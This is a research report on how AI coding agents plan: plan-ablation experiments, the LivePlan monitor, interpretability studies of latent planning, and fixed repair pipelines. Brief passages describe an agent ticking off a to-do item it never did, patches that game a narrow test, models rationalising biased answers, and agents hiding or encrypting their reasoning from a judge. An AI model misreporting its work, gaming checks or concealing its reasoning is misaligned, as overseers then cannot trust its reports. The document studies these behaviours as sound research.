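Naur doubted that documents could convey the most important knowledge about a program. In his view, programmers build a "theory" of the program, an understanding that lets them explain how it corresponds to the world, justify each part, and see how best to change it. In one of his two cases, one group wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a second group extended it. The second group had the full documentation and annotated code, but in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing structure and would have destroyed its simplicity. The first group spotted these problems instantly. Later programmers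 worked on the compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

In the other case, the people who diagnosed faults in a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines had worked with it for years. They relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them.

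Naur concludes that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone. His two cases, drawn from his own experience or from people who were there, show only that the documents weren't enough for those readers, and a different reader might learn more from the same text. His point about testing is stronger. He observes that programmers can often make a change in many ways that all run correctly, so testing the program's behaviour can't distinguish changes that fit the design from patches that make the next change harder.

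### Which demands call for lookahead

An agent can often handle dependencies and internal interfaces by responding to good feedback. It doesn't need to predict that a change will break the sales report if a type checker reports the error a second later. Debugging is similar once a test reproduces the fault, although choosing experiments well reduces the number of runs. When a change breaks something without producing an error, as with the bare number that could mean dollars or euros, the agent has to search for the affected files or anticipate them.

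Handling unstated requirements mainly requires remembering the goal, along with some knowledge of the world. To have a reason to reject the $6 subtraction, an agent must remember that the goal is to "charge dollar customers the right amount", not just to "make this invoice come to $30". Long debugging sessions also require memory, because the agent has to track what earlier tests ruled out, on what assumptions, and which failed fixes are still in the code. A notes file can hold all of this.

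Planning is hardest to replace when a choice is difficult to undo, because feedback arrives after the damage. Choosing between serious options, such as storing the currency with each order or deriving it from the customer's country, takes lookahead, but someone else may have done that thinking long ago. Many programmers follow the rule that an amount of money should always be stored with its currency, and a model trained on their code could pick up the habit without considering how either option would affect refunds.

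## Explicit plans in coding agents, and what happens when they are removed

Coding agents put some of their plans in writing, so a researcher can delete a plan, run the agent again and count how many tasks it still completes. This tests fairly directly whether the agent needed the plan. The same test is much harder to run on planning that happens inside the model and never appears in its text.

### Where an agent keeps its plan

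The simplest kind of plan is a list of steps in the standing instructions at the start of the prompt. The scaffold's designers write the list once and use it for every job. For bug fixing, the steps might be to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, edit the code and check the result. The list contains nothing about any particular bug, so the designers were planning for bug fixing in general.

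In a plan mode, such as the one in Claude Code, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan for a job before it edits anything. The mug shop's owner might get a proposal to convert prices at checkout, notice that it leaves out refunds, and ask for a step on them. The final plan would then be partly the owner's work, so working dollar refunds wouldn't show that the model could have planned them alone.

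The model writes a to-do list through a tool call, like the plan-updating tool in Codex, and updates it during the run, marking off items as it goes. The list becomes part of the trajectory, so it is included in the model's next prompt. But nothing in the basic loop makes the model follow the list, so an agent could mark "update refunds" as done without opening the refund code.

When the scaffold shortens a long conversation, the agent can still reopen a plan file saved on disk. OpenAI published Aaron Friel's guide *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* in 2025, and *Code as Agent Harness* lists it alongside a later OpenAI article on long tasks in Codex. A plan file for the shop could also record why each order stores its currency, much as Parnas and Clements wanted human programmers to record the reasons for their decisions. The agent still has to know that the file exists, so it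 helps to mention it in the standing instructions, which the scaffold sends every time.

The main agent can also give work to sub-agents, each a separate run of the loop with its own prompt and subgoal. It might ask one to list every place where the shop stores an amount of money, and get back the list without the hundred file excerpts behind it. *Spine* (2026), a paper about managing context in long coding tasks, describes such work as nested, with an agent starting one subtask while another is still open and each taking several rounds of the loop. The scaffold has to select which parts of the history go into each call. If the sub-agent that edits invoices is never told about the decision to store currencies, it may decide differently. Devin's customers have to divide some of the work themselves.

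### A scaffold with almost no planning machinery

Coding agents can do very well on bug fixes without a special planning tool. The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench built an early scaffold called SWE-agent, and later a much smaller one called mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, a command line. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, put the agent itself at about 100 lines of Python. Each step adds to the end of the conversation, and there is no special tool for plans, although a model could still use bash to write a to-do file. According to the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, SWE-agent put a lot of emphasis on special tools and interfaces, but a year later better models had made much of this unnecessary.

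The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests from open-source projects) that people have checked for clarity. They run the models in mini-SWE-agent, which they describe as "just a simple ReAct agent loop", meaning that the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. It resolved 97.0% of the issues in mini-SWE-agent, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%.

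The leaderboard also lists two older models in both the minimal scaffold and their developers' own products. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% of the issues in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT 5.5 resolved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. However, the mini-SWE-agent runs cost two to three times as much per issue and took about four times as long. The extra work may explain their higher scores, so these results don't show that richer scaffolds make agents worse.

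These results also don't show what an agent can do without a plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that mini-SWE-agent's prompt contains much the same four-step plan as SWE-agent's. The benchmark's issues are also small. Human annotators estimated that 455 of the 500 would take less than an hour to fix, so an agent has little chance to make the kind of mistake that causes trouble weeks later.

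### Eight versions of one plan

To find out what the four-step plan contributes, Liu and colleagues changed it in several ways and ran SWE-agent with each version. The standard plan has these phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the files relevant to the issue.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the application's code.
4. Validation: run the reproduction test again and write further tests to check the fix.

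They tested four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised for coding. The main experiment covered 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A smaller one covered the 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro that at least one model could resolve with the standard plan. SWE-bench Pro is harder, and its issues are less likely to have been in the models' training data. The total of 21,120 trajectories matches ten runs per issue for each model, with one run for each of the eight plan settings and two repeats of the standard one.

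The team also checked whether the agents followed the plan, using a program that assigns each action to a phase. Reading files counts as navigation, and editing the application counts as patching. Writing a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running tests that were already in the repository counts as outside the plan. Two authors labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

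From these labels the program calculates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases that first appear in the right relative order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together. It falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

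The overall score is the cube root of the product of phase compliance, order compliance and phase fidelity. In one of the team's example trajectories, the agent writes a reproduction test at step 1, first navigates at step 5, edits the code at step 8 and validates at step 10. All four planned phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. In the plan's order, the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. If nothing falls outside the plan, phase fidelity is 1 and the score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. If the agent had also run the repository's existing tests, which are not in the plan, phase fidelity would be 4/5 and the score about 0.84.

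This agent scored 0.91 but failed to fix its bug. In another example, the agent reads some files, edits one and submits the result without writing any tests. Its phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5, so its score is about 0.63. The score measures which kinds of steps an agent took and when it first took them. However, a useless test raises the score as much as a good one, and running the existing tests lowers it, even though doing so is often sensible.

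With the standard plan in the prompt, Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added its own steps. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left out or reordered parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least.

Successful runs had significantly higher scores than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 mini's failed runs scored slightly higher than its successful ones, which could also be chance. GPT-5 mini tended to follow the plan on hard issues, which would produce such a pattern even if the plan helped every time. The experiments that changed the plan are therefore better evidence of its effect.

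### What changed when the plan changed

The effects on the number of issues resolved, relative to the standard plan, were as follows on SWE-bench Verified:

| Change to the plan | Effect on issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Whole plan removed | Small drop for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, large drop for the DeepSeek models, above all R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Drop for all four models, largest for DeepSeek-R1 |
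| Validation left out | Large drop for GPT-5 mini, slight drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Very small drop for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved ahead of reproduction | Moderate drop for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, rise from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3 |
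| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rise across the models |

When Liu and colleagues removed the whole plan, the prompt contained only the issue and a general instruction to make changes that satisfied it. Most of Devstral-small's runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. GPT-5 mini kept much of this order but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly read some files, edited the code and stopped. The team concludes that models learn such routines in training and fall back on them when the prompt doesn't supply a plan.

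This helps to explain which models' performance dropped most. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already tended to follow something like the plan, so including it in the prompt added little. An agent can therefore still have a plan after it is deleted from the prompt, and a small drop in performance doesn't show that the task needs no planning. It also doesn't show that the model was looking ahead, since writing a test before editing may just be a habit from training.

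DeepSeek-R1's results should count for less as evidence about planning, because small changes in the prompt's wording left the model unable to use its tools. When the team left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool requests in the wrong format on 349 issues, and the runs ended after repeated errors. Adding a harmless request for a summary at the end led to the same kind of failure on 413 issues.

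The harm from incomplete plans is clearer in the other models. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. They may have treated the shorter plan as complete and so skipped tests they would otherwise have written. GPT-5 mini performed much worse without the validation phase, which had allowed it to catch and fix its own wrong patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan.

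Adding a step to the plan could also hurt. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to run the existing tests first filled its context with long test output, and it spent effort on the test environment instead of the bug. Devstral-small followed the plan less closely, often writing a test to reproduce the bug first even when the plan put the patch before reproduction.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only change that helped consistently. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely with reminders, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues argue that the plan otherwise loses influence as the conversation fills up with file contents and error messages, and that the reminders kept agents from starting side tasks such as exploring unrelated directories. A reminder of the issue alone might also bring an agent back to the task, and none of the eight settings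 separates that effect from the plan's, so it isn't clear how much the plan itself contributed.

On the 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and editing without reaching validation. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a general plan gives too little guidance on harder issues, but 31 issues are too few to support a firm conclusion.

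### Issues that agents resolved only without the plan

Without the plan, every model also resolved some issues that it had failed to resolve with the plan. Each model's total still fell, so it must have lost more issues than it gained. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gained 23 issues, so it must have lost at least 24 of the 191 it had resolved with the plan. GPT-5 mini gained 34 and lost at least 35, although its overall drop was small.

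Much of this turnover is chance, because the same agent can succeed on an issue in one run and fail in the next. The team ran the standard plan three times and separated the issues with the same result every time from those whose result changed:

| Model | Resolved only without the plan | Of these, on issues with stable results | Issues with changing results in three runs with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
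| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 4 | 174 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 7 | 210 |
| Devstral-small | 28 | 16 | 189 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 4 | 96 |

So 96 apparent gains shrink to 31, and some of those may be luck too. If an agent has a 20% chance of resolving an issue with or without the plan, the chance that it fails three times with the plan and then succeeds in a single run without it is 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 10%. The total number of trajectories implies that the team ran the other settings only once, so a few results like this are likely. The five issues that DeepSeek-V3 gained under the new order of phases also look like noise, since its success rate on issues with stable results went from 38.3% to 38%.

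The team found a common pattern in the issues that agents resolved only without the plan. With the plan, the agent wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then kept changing the patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and produced a correct patch. Writing such tests is a known weakness of agents. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, studied five repair agents with the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and found that they frequently failed to reproduce the reported issue. A plan can therefore lead to a worse result when the agent carries out a sensible step badly.

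Liu and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the correct patches: the model may have seen the solution in its training data. In that case, the plan would have interfered with recalling the answer, and we could learn little from the result about whether planning helps with a new problem.

### Correcting the agent during a run

A plan repeated every five steps appears whether or not the agent needs reminding. Several of the same researchers built LivePlan, a system that intervenes only when a run appears to be going wrong (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*). After the agent proposes an action, but before the scaffold runs it, an ordinary program checks the trajectory against a set of rules. It looks for skipped phases, loops of repeated thoughts or actions, returns to an earlier action, and stretches of seven or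 more steps in one phase.

LivePlan blocks an action and adds advice to the conversation if the agent is about to edit code before finding the bug, submit without testing, or repeat the same loop. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed. For less serious patterns, such as a long search through the files, it allows the action and adds the advice afterwards. The advice can be a fixed message or come from a stronger language model, which reads the recent steps and recommends what to do next but doesn't write a new plan for the whole job.

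SWE-agent resolved more issues with LivePlan on all three models tested. On the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, the success rate rose from 21.8% to 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 58.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. The gains on SWE-bench Verified were between 5 and 11.2 percentage points.

Across both benchmarks, LivePlan turned 244 failures into successes and 37 successes into failures. Of the 244 runs that improved, 128 had repeated loops, and LivePlan eliminated these in 104 of them. It also eliminated plan violations in 37 of the 72 runs that had them. These counts cover only runs that ended in success, so they probably overstate how often the corrections work. Among all finished runs, the share with either a loop or a plan violation fell from 55.6% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Pro and from 40.3% to 13.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that reduction follows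 from the design, since LivePlan blocks actions that would count as loops or violations.

Better compliance alone probably explains little of the improvement in success. In one comparison, the team kept the rules but allowed only fixed messages, without advice from a stronger model. When the team ran DeepSeek-V3 twice without help, its results were consistent on 222 SWE-bench Pro issues, 44 of which it resolved. It resolved 45 of the 222 with the fixed messages and 60 with the full system. The fixed messages made no difference for MiniMax-M2.5 on issues where its unaided results were consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost 4 percentage points from them.

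Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the stronger model, which may supply knowledge about the bug as well as help the weaker model stay on course. In one run the team describes, the stronger model named all five elements of the correct repair, but the weaker model later undid one of them and submitted an incomplete patch. If LivePlan handled the mug shop's refunds correctly, the idea of storing each order's currency could easily have come from the stronger model.

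A complete plan from the same stronger model helped much less. The team compared LivePlan with SAGE, in which the stronger model reads a finished run, writes a new plan, and has the agent start again. SAGE helped Gemini 2.5 Flash by 5 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro but made the other two models worse. In one case the new plan included an edit to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps trying to find the file and finished without a patch for an issue it had previously resolved. Advice about the next step can be wrong too, but the adviser can correct it after seeing what happened. Soares doubts complete advance plans for a similar reason. LivePlan avoids the problem through repeated feedback, without anyone comparing long sequences of future steps.

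### Plans for longer jobs

The plan that Liu and colleagues removed was a checklist for fixing bugs, the same for every issue. A plan that an agent devises for one job is more specific. For the shop, an agent might plan to change the orders table first, because refunds and the sales report will both depend on it. The experiments show that a general routine helps some models and that reminders help too, but not what happens when an agent loses a plan with that kind of dependency in it.

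The models weren't the strongest of 2026 either. GPT-5 mini resolves 60.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's runs, about 36 percentage points less than Claude Opus 5. Stronger models may have learned the routine more thoroughly, so their performance may drop even less without a written copy of it. But they may also be better at making their own plans, so their performance may drop more if they lose their notes partway through a long task. The results for weaker models don't show which effect is larger.

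*Spine* lists two newer benchmarks whose tasks would suit such an experiment: SWE-Milestone, where an agent completes a series of interdependent milestones in the same repository, and ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a whole program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. An experimenter could give the same agent these tasks with a to-do list or plan file, without one, and with an equally long plan written for a different task. If the correct plan helped much more than the wrong one, its contents would matter. Equal results would suggest that the agent benefits from having any list to return to, or doesn't use the list at all.

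*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in large software systems, distinguishes two ways that plans fail. A judge examines the agent's process without knowing whether the job succeeded. The judge classes a plan as flawed if it could never have met the requirement, and as abandoned if it was reasonable but the agent departed from it without justification. For the shop, a plan that never mentions refunds would be flawed, and one that lists refunds would be abandoned if the agent never touched the refund code. Reminding the agent of its plan might help in the second case but would only repeat the mistake in the first. Some agents hide or encrypt their reasoning, which leaves the judge with less evidence about the plan.

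## Planning inside the language model

Two of the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment kept to much of the usual order of steps without a written plan. This may have been habit, but the network may also have internally computed something about later steps that influenced the current one. A trajectory looks the same either way, so researchers examine the model's activations and alter them to see how its behavior changes.

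### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by what an internal representation of a word or concept does. It has to meet two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, further ahead than the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

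Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. To meet both conditions in the mug shop example, a representation of refunds would have to make the model add a currency column to the orders table and later write the refund code.

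Many earlier studies relied only on a probe, a small program that predicts the model's later output from its current activations, and took its success as a sign of planning. For example, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the internal states of a Llama and a Qwen model predict later items in a random sequence, though much less accurately for items further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe would also succeed on a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

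### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provided causal evidence of planning in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To examine how the model did this, the team used a second network to break its activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept.

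Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, so the result meets both conditions. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

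The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the team explained this by saying that either its tools had missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

### Planning and improvising in short programs

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in code. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. They chose 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model, which has extra training in following requests, solves correctly. For a given token in the model's answer, their method works like this:

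1. Find the features that explain the model's choice of that token. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, there are about 42 million combinations to consider. The team keeps a small set that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction, usually 20,000 to 30,000 of them.
2. Of these, keep the features that promote some token the model writes later.
3. Suppress those features and let the model continue. The team counts this as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears from the answer.
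4. Trace the effect back to the earliest position where it occurs.
5. Label the remaining features as improvisation if they affect the later token only just before the model writes it.

One exercise is to write a function that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and would normally continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The `x[1]` tells Python to sort by the second item in each pair, since Python counts from 0. A feature promoting "1" was already active at the word "sorted", before the model wrote the comma, and the "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. With such features suppressed, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma. The result, `return sorted(marks)`, sorts by subject name and fails the tests.

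The comma is the best evidence of planning here, because the line needs one only if a sorting rule follows. But the test can't rule out that the feature simply stores the request to use the "second value". In that case, suppressing the feature removed information about the task, and the model need not have compared different ways to finish the line.

The method found planning in 13 of the 60 exercises and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppression made the model write nonsense. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar exercises, and even from one token to the next. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it did each. Given the carrot line, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of planning.

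They also tested the base model, without instruction tuning, on the 24 labelled exercises. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24, the chance of all six being planning exercises would be about 1%. However, the planning exercises may just be harder. Latent plans can also be wrong. On an exercise that needed a mathematical formula, the base model's features promoted both the correct formula and an incorrect one, and it wrote the incorrect one until the team suppressed the features promoting it.

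### How latent planning changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it has to take into account that "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and of the two models in between, the larger did better.

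Features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting them to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on failed examples made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features didn't help. Zeroing or boosting the word features had little effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article, which the model tends to write anyway. In a similar task, models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

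The models planned less when they wrote couplets. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the new second line and had the model fill it in, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the words of the new line than after those of the original, so it hadn't chosen the new words to lead up to the rhyme. The researchers found some planning over short phrases, such as "in the night", in a small minority of couplets.

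Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used larger models and took activations from a poem with a different rhyme. They inserted these either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it, and counted how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
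| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the three largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The others seem to keep attending to the first line's last word as they write. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts. It also counted final rhymes without testing whether the words before them led up to the new ending, so even the Gemma-3-27B result is evidence only for the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

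In September 2026, Jacopin reported that the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't hold in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but didn't change the rhyme. In a typical case, injecting "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the original rhyme.

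The choice of features could explain this result, since Jacopin looked for ones that promote rhyming words, and a plan might take another form. So for one of the models, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin calls the finding a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models.

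### Whether written reasoning drives the agent's actions

Most coding agents also reason in text before they act. An agent investigating why the invoice total is wrong might write that the tax file is probably adding tax twice, and that it will order four mugs in euros to check. This text contains a hypothesis and a subgoal, but the model might have already chosen its next command and written the reasoning to fit. *What's the plan?*, a 2026 paper on implicit planning, cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers and the models often wrote justifications for those answers. It argues that the models must have been considering the answer before they wrote the justification.

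*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a direct test in which an experimenter replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the final answers. For the shop, the experimenter could change "each order must store its currency" to "only the checkout page needs to change" and see whether the agent still edits the orders table.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a similar experiment on small file-moving agents. The agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. It occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files broke the locking rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. Most of the benefit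 remained when the scaffold deleted the reasoning after each step, so the model mainly needed to reason at the moment of acting.

The content of the reasoning mattered too. Neither a row of dots as long as the reasoning nor an accurate table of the locks helped as much. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock reversed, the agent acted on that reasoning even though it contradicted the agent's own history.

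Outdated notes could cause mistakes. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked before a message reported a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in its prompt and in 10 when it wasn't. With the note and fresh reasoning, it did so in 21. Similarly, a coding agent's plan file might record that refunds work and mislead the agent after a later edit breaks them.

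In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model decides which way to move. They tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a locked door and a key, much like the one Arghal and colleagues used. At many points in the model's reasoning, they forced it to choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text stated the choice explicitly, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

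Even so, when Okcu and colleagues transplanted part of the reasoning from another decision, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. This is compatible with decisions being made early, because the first half of the reasoning can determine the choice before it appears in the second half. Written reasoning therefore seems to influence what these agents do, but the sentence announcing a decision doesn't reliably show when the model made it. The file-moving task also mostly requires tracking the current state, so better results on it needn't involve planning.

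### From a few words to a software project

The latent plans in these experiments cover a phrase, a line of verse or part of one short function. In the shop job, thousands of tokens and dozens of commands could separate the edit to the orders table from the refund code that depends on it. To run a comparable experiment, researchers would look for a representation of refunds that is active while the agent edits the table, suppress it, and see whether the agent leaves out the currency column and later writes faulty refund code. None of these teams tried this, and none studied the models that now lead SWE-bench Verified. Hanna and Ameisen say researchers lack the auxiliary networks needed to find features in most large open models.

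There is some reason to expect more latent planning in coding agents than in the models tested so far. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because it learns by predicting existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. A model that is trained with rewards on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, as a coding agent does when it finds that it never stored the currency. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this hypothesis.

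A latent plan in a coding agent would also depend on the text in its prompt, because the model computes its activations from that text. If the scaffold shortens the conversation to a summary that doesn't mention refunds, the agent can lose any latent or written plan for handling them.

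## Fixed pipelines that repair code without an agent

A coding agent can plan badly or lose its plan partway through because the model decides what to do next at every step. A fixed pipeline takes that decision away from the model. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign describe a program, tested on real bug reports, that repairs bugs "without letting the LLM decide future actions or operate with complex tools". Many other groups were building increasingly complex agents at the time, but the team argued that these agents misused their tools, made poor choices over runs of 30 or 40 turns, and let one wrong step distort all the later ones.

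### One bug report, from file to patch

Suppose the bug report is about the mug shop's wrong invoice, where two mugs come to $36 instead of $30 because of the rule in the tax file. With the settings from the paper, Agentless would go through these steps:

1. The program shows the model the report and a tree of the shop's file names, without any code, and asks which files probably need a change. It also searches the code for passages that resemble the report, after the model has ruled out irrelevant folders. From the two lists it keeps three files, say currency, delivery and tax.
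2. The model sees a skeleton of these files, containing the headings of functions but not their contents, and picks the functions worth reading.
3. The model reads those functions in full and names the lines to edit. It does this four times, which gives four sets of locations.
4. For each set, the model sees the code within ten lines of each location and writes ten patches, making 40 in total.
5. The model writes 40 versions of a test that orders two mugs and prints "Issue resolved" if the total is $30 and "Issue reproduced" if it is wrong. The program runs them on the unrepaired shop, throws out any that don't reproduce the fault, and keeps the most common of the rest.
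6. The program runs the shop's existing tests to find the ones that pass, and the model strikes out any that a correct repair ought to change. The rest serve as regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works. The program keeps the patches that fail the fewest of them.
7. Of those patches, the program keeps the ones that make the new test print "Issue resolved". It ignores differences in spacing and comments, and submits whichever patch occurs most often.

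Suppose twelve patches reach the vote. Seven delete the tax rule, three exempt dollar orders from it, and two subtract $6 from every dollar invoice. All twelve pass because the test covers only an order for two mugs. Agentless submits the deletion, but it would have submitted the subtraction if that had been the most common patch.

The model makes a judgement in most of these steps, and it may plan within a single answer. But it can't open a fourth file, run its own experiments or go back to an earlier step.

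### The plan in the program

In the late-2024 version of the paper, Agentless with GPT-4o resolved 32.00% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent resolved 18.33% with the same model, at $2.53 per issue. No open-source agent in the comparison resolved more issues than Agentless, but several closed commercial agents did, and the best resolved 43.00%.

Agentless did well because its designers had already worked out the steps for repairing a typical bug and written them into the program. These steps resemble the four-phase plan that Liu and colleagues removed from SWE-agent's prompt. Because Agentless is an ordinary program, it can't skip a step the way an agent can skip a phase that exists only in its prompt.

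Xia and colleagues measured what some of these design choices contributed. When they skipped the skeleton step, the model found the right lines in 47.00% of issues instead of 50.67%, and this part of the search cost three times as much. Voting alone would have resolved 77 issues. Adding the regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests as well raised it to 96.

The pipeline also relied on making many attempts. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 issues, but the selection steps failed to choose a correct patch for 30 of them. The reproduction tests were often poor. The model wrote a test that reproduced the fault for 213 issues, but only 94 of these tests passed once the project developers' repair was applied.

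### When the diagnosis is wrong

Each step in Agentless receives only what the previous step passed on. In 81.67% of issues, the three chosen files included everything the developers had edited, and in 58.33% the chosen functions did. These figures are not strict limits on how many issues Agentless can fix, because a bug can sometimes be repaired somewhere else. If the first step had picked the invoice, currency and delivery files, the model would never have been given the tax rule. All 40 patches might then fail the reproduction test. A programmer would take that as a sign that the fault is in another file, but Agentless ignores the test in that case and chooses a patch by vote.

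*PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Agentless as too rigid because it can only start again after validation fails, and can't revise its diagnosis, patches or reproduction test. The paper calls Agentless's approach "human-based planning", as opposed to "agent-based planning", in which the model determines the workflow.

PatchPilot follows a workflow designed by people but can return to earlier steps. If no patch passes every test, the program gives the model the best one along with its test results and asks for an improved batch. If the new batch doesn't pass any additional tests, the program searches for the fault again, using the failures as evidence, which could lead it to a file the first search missed. It continues until a patch passes every test or it reaches a limit on the number of patches.

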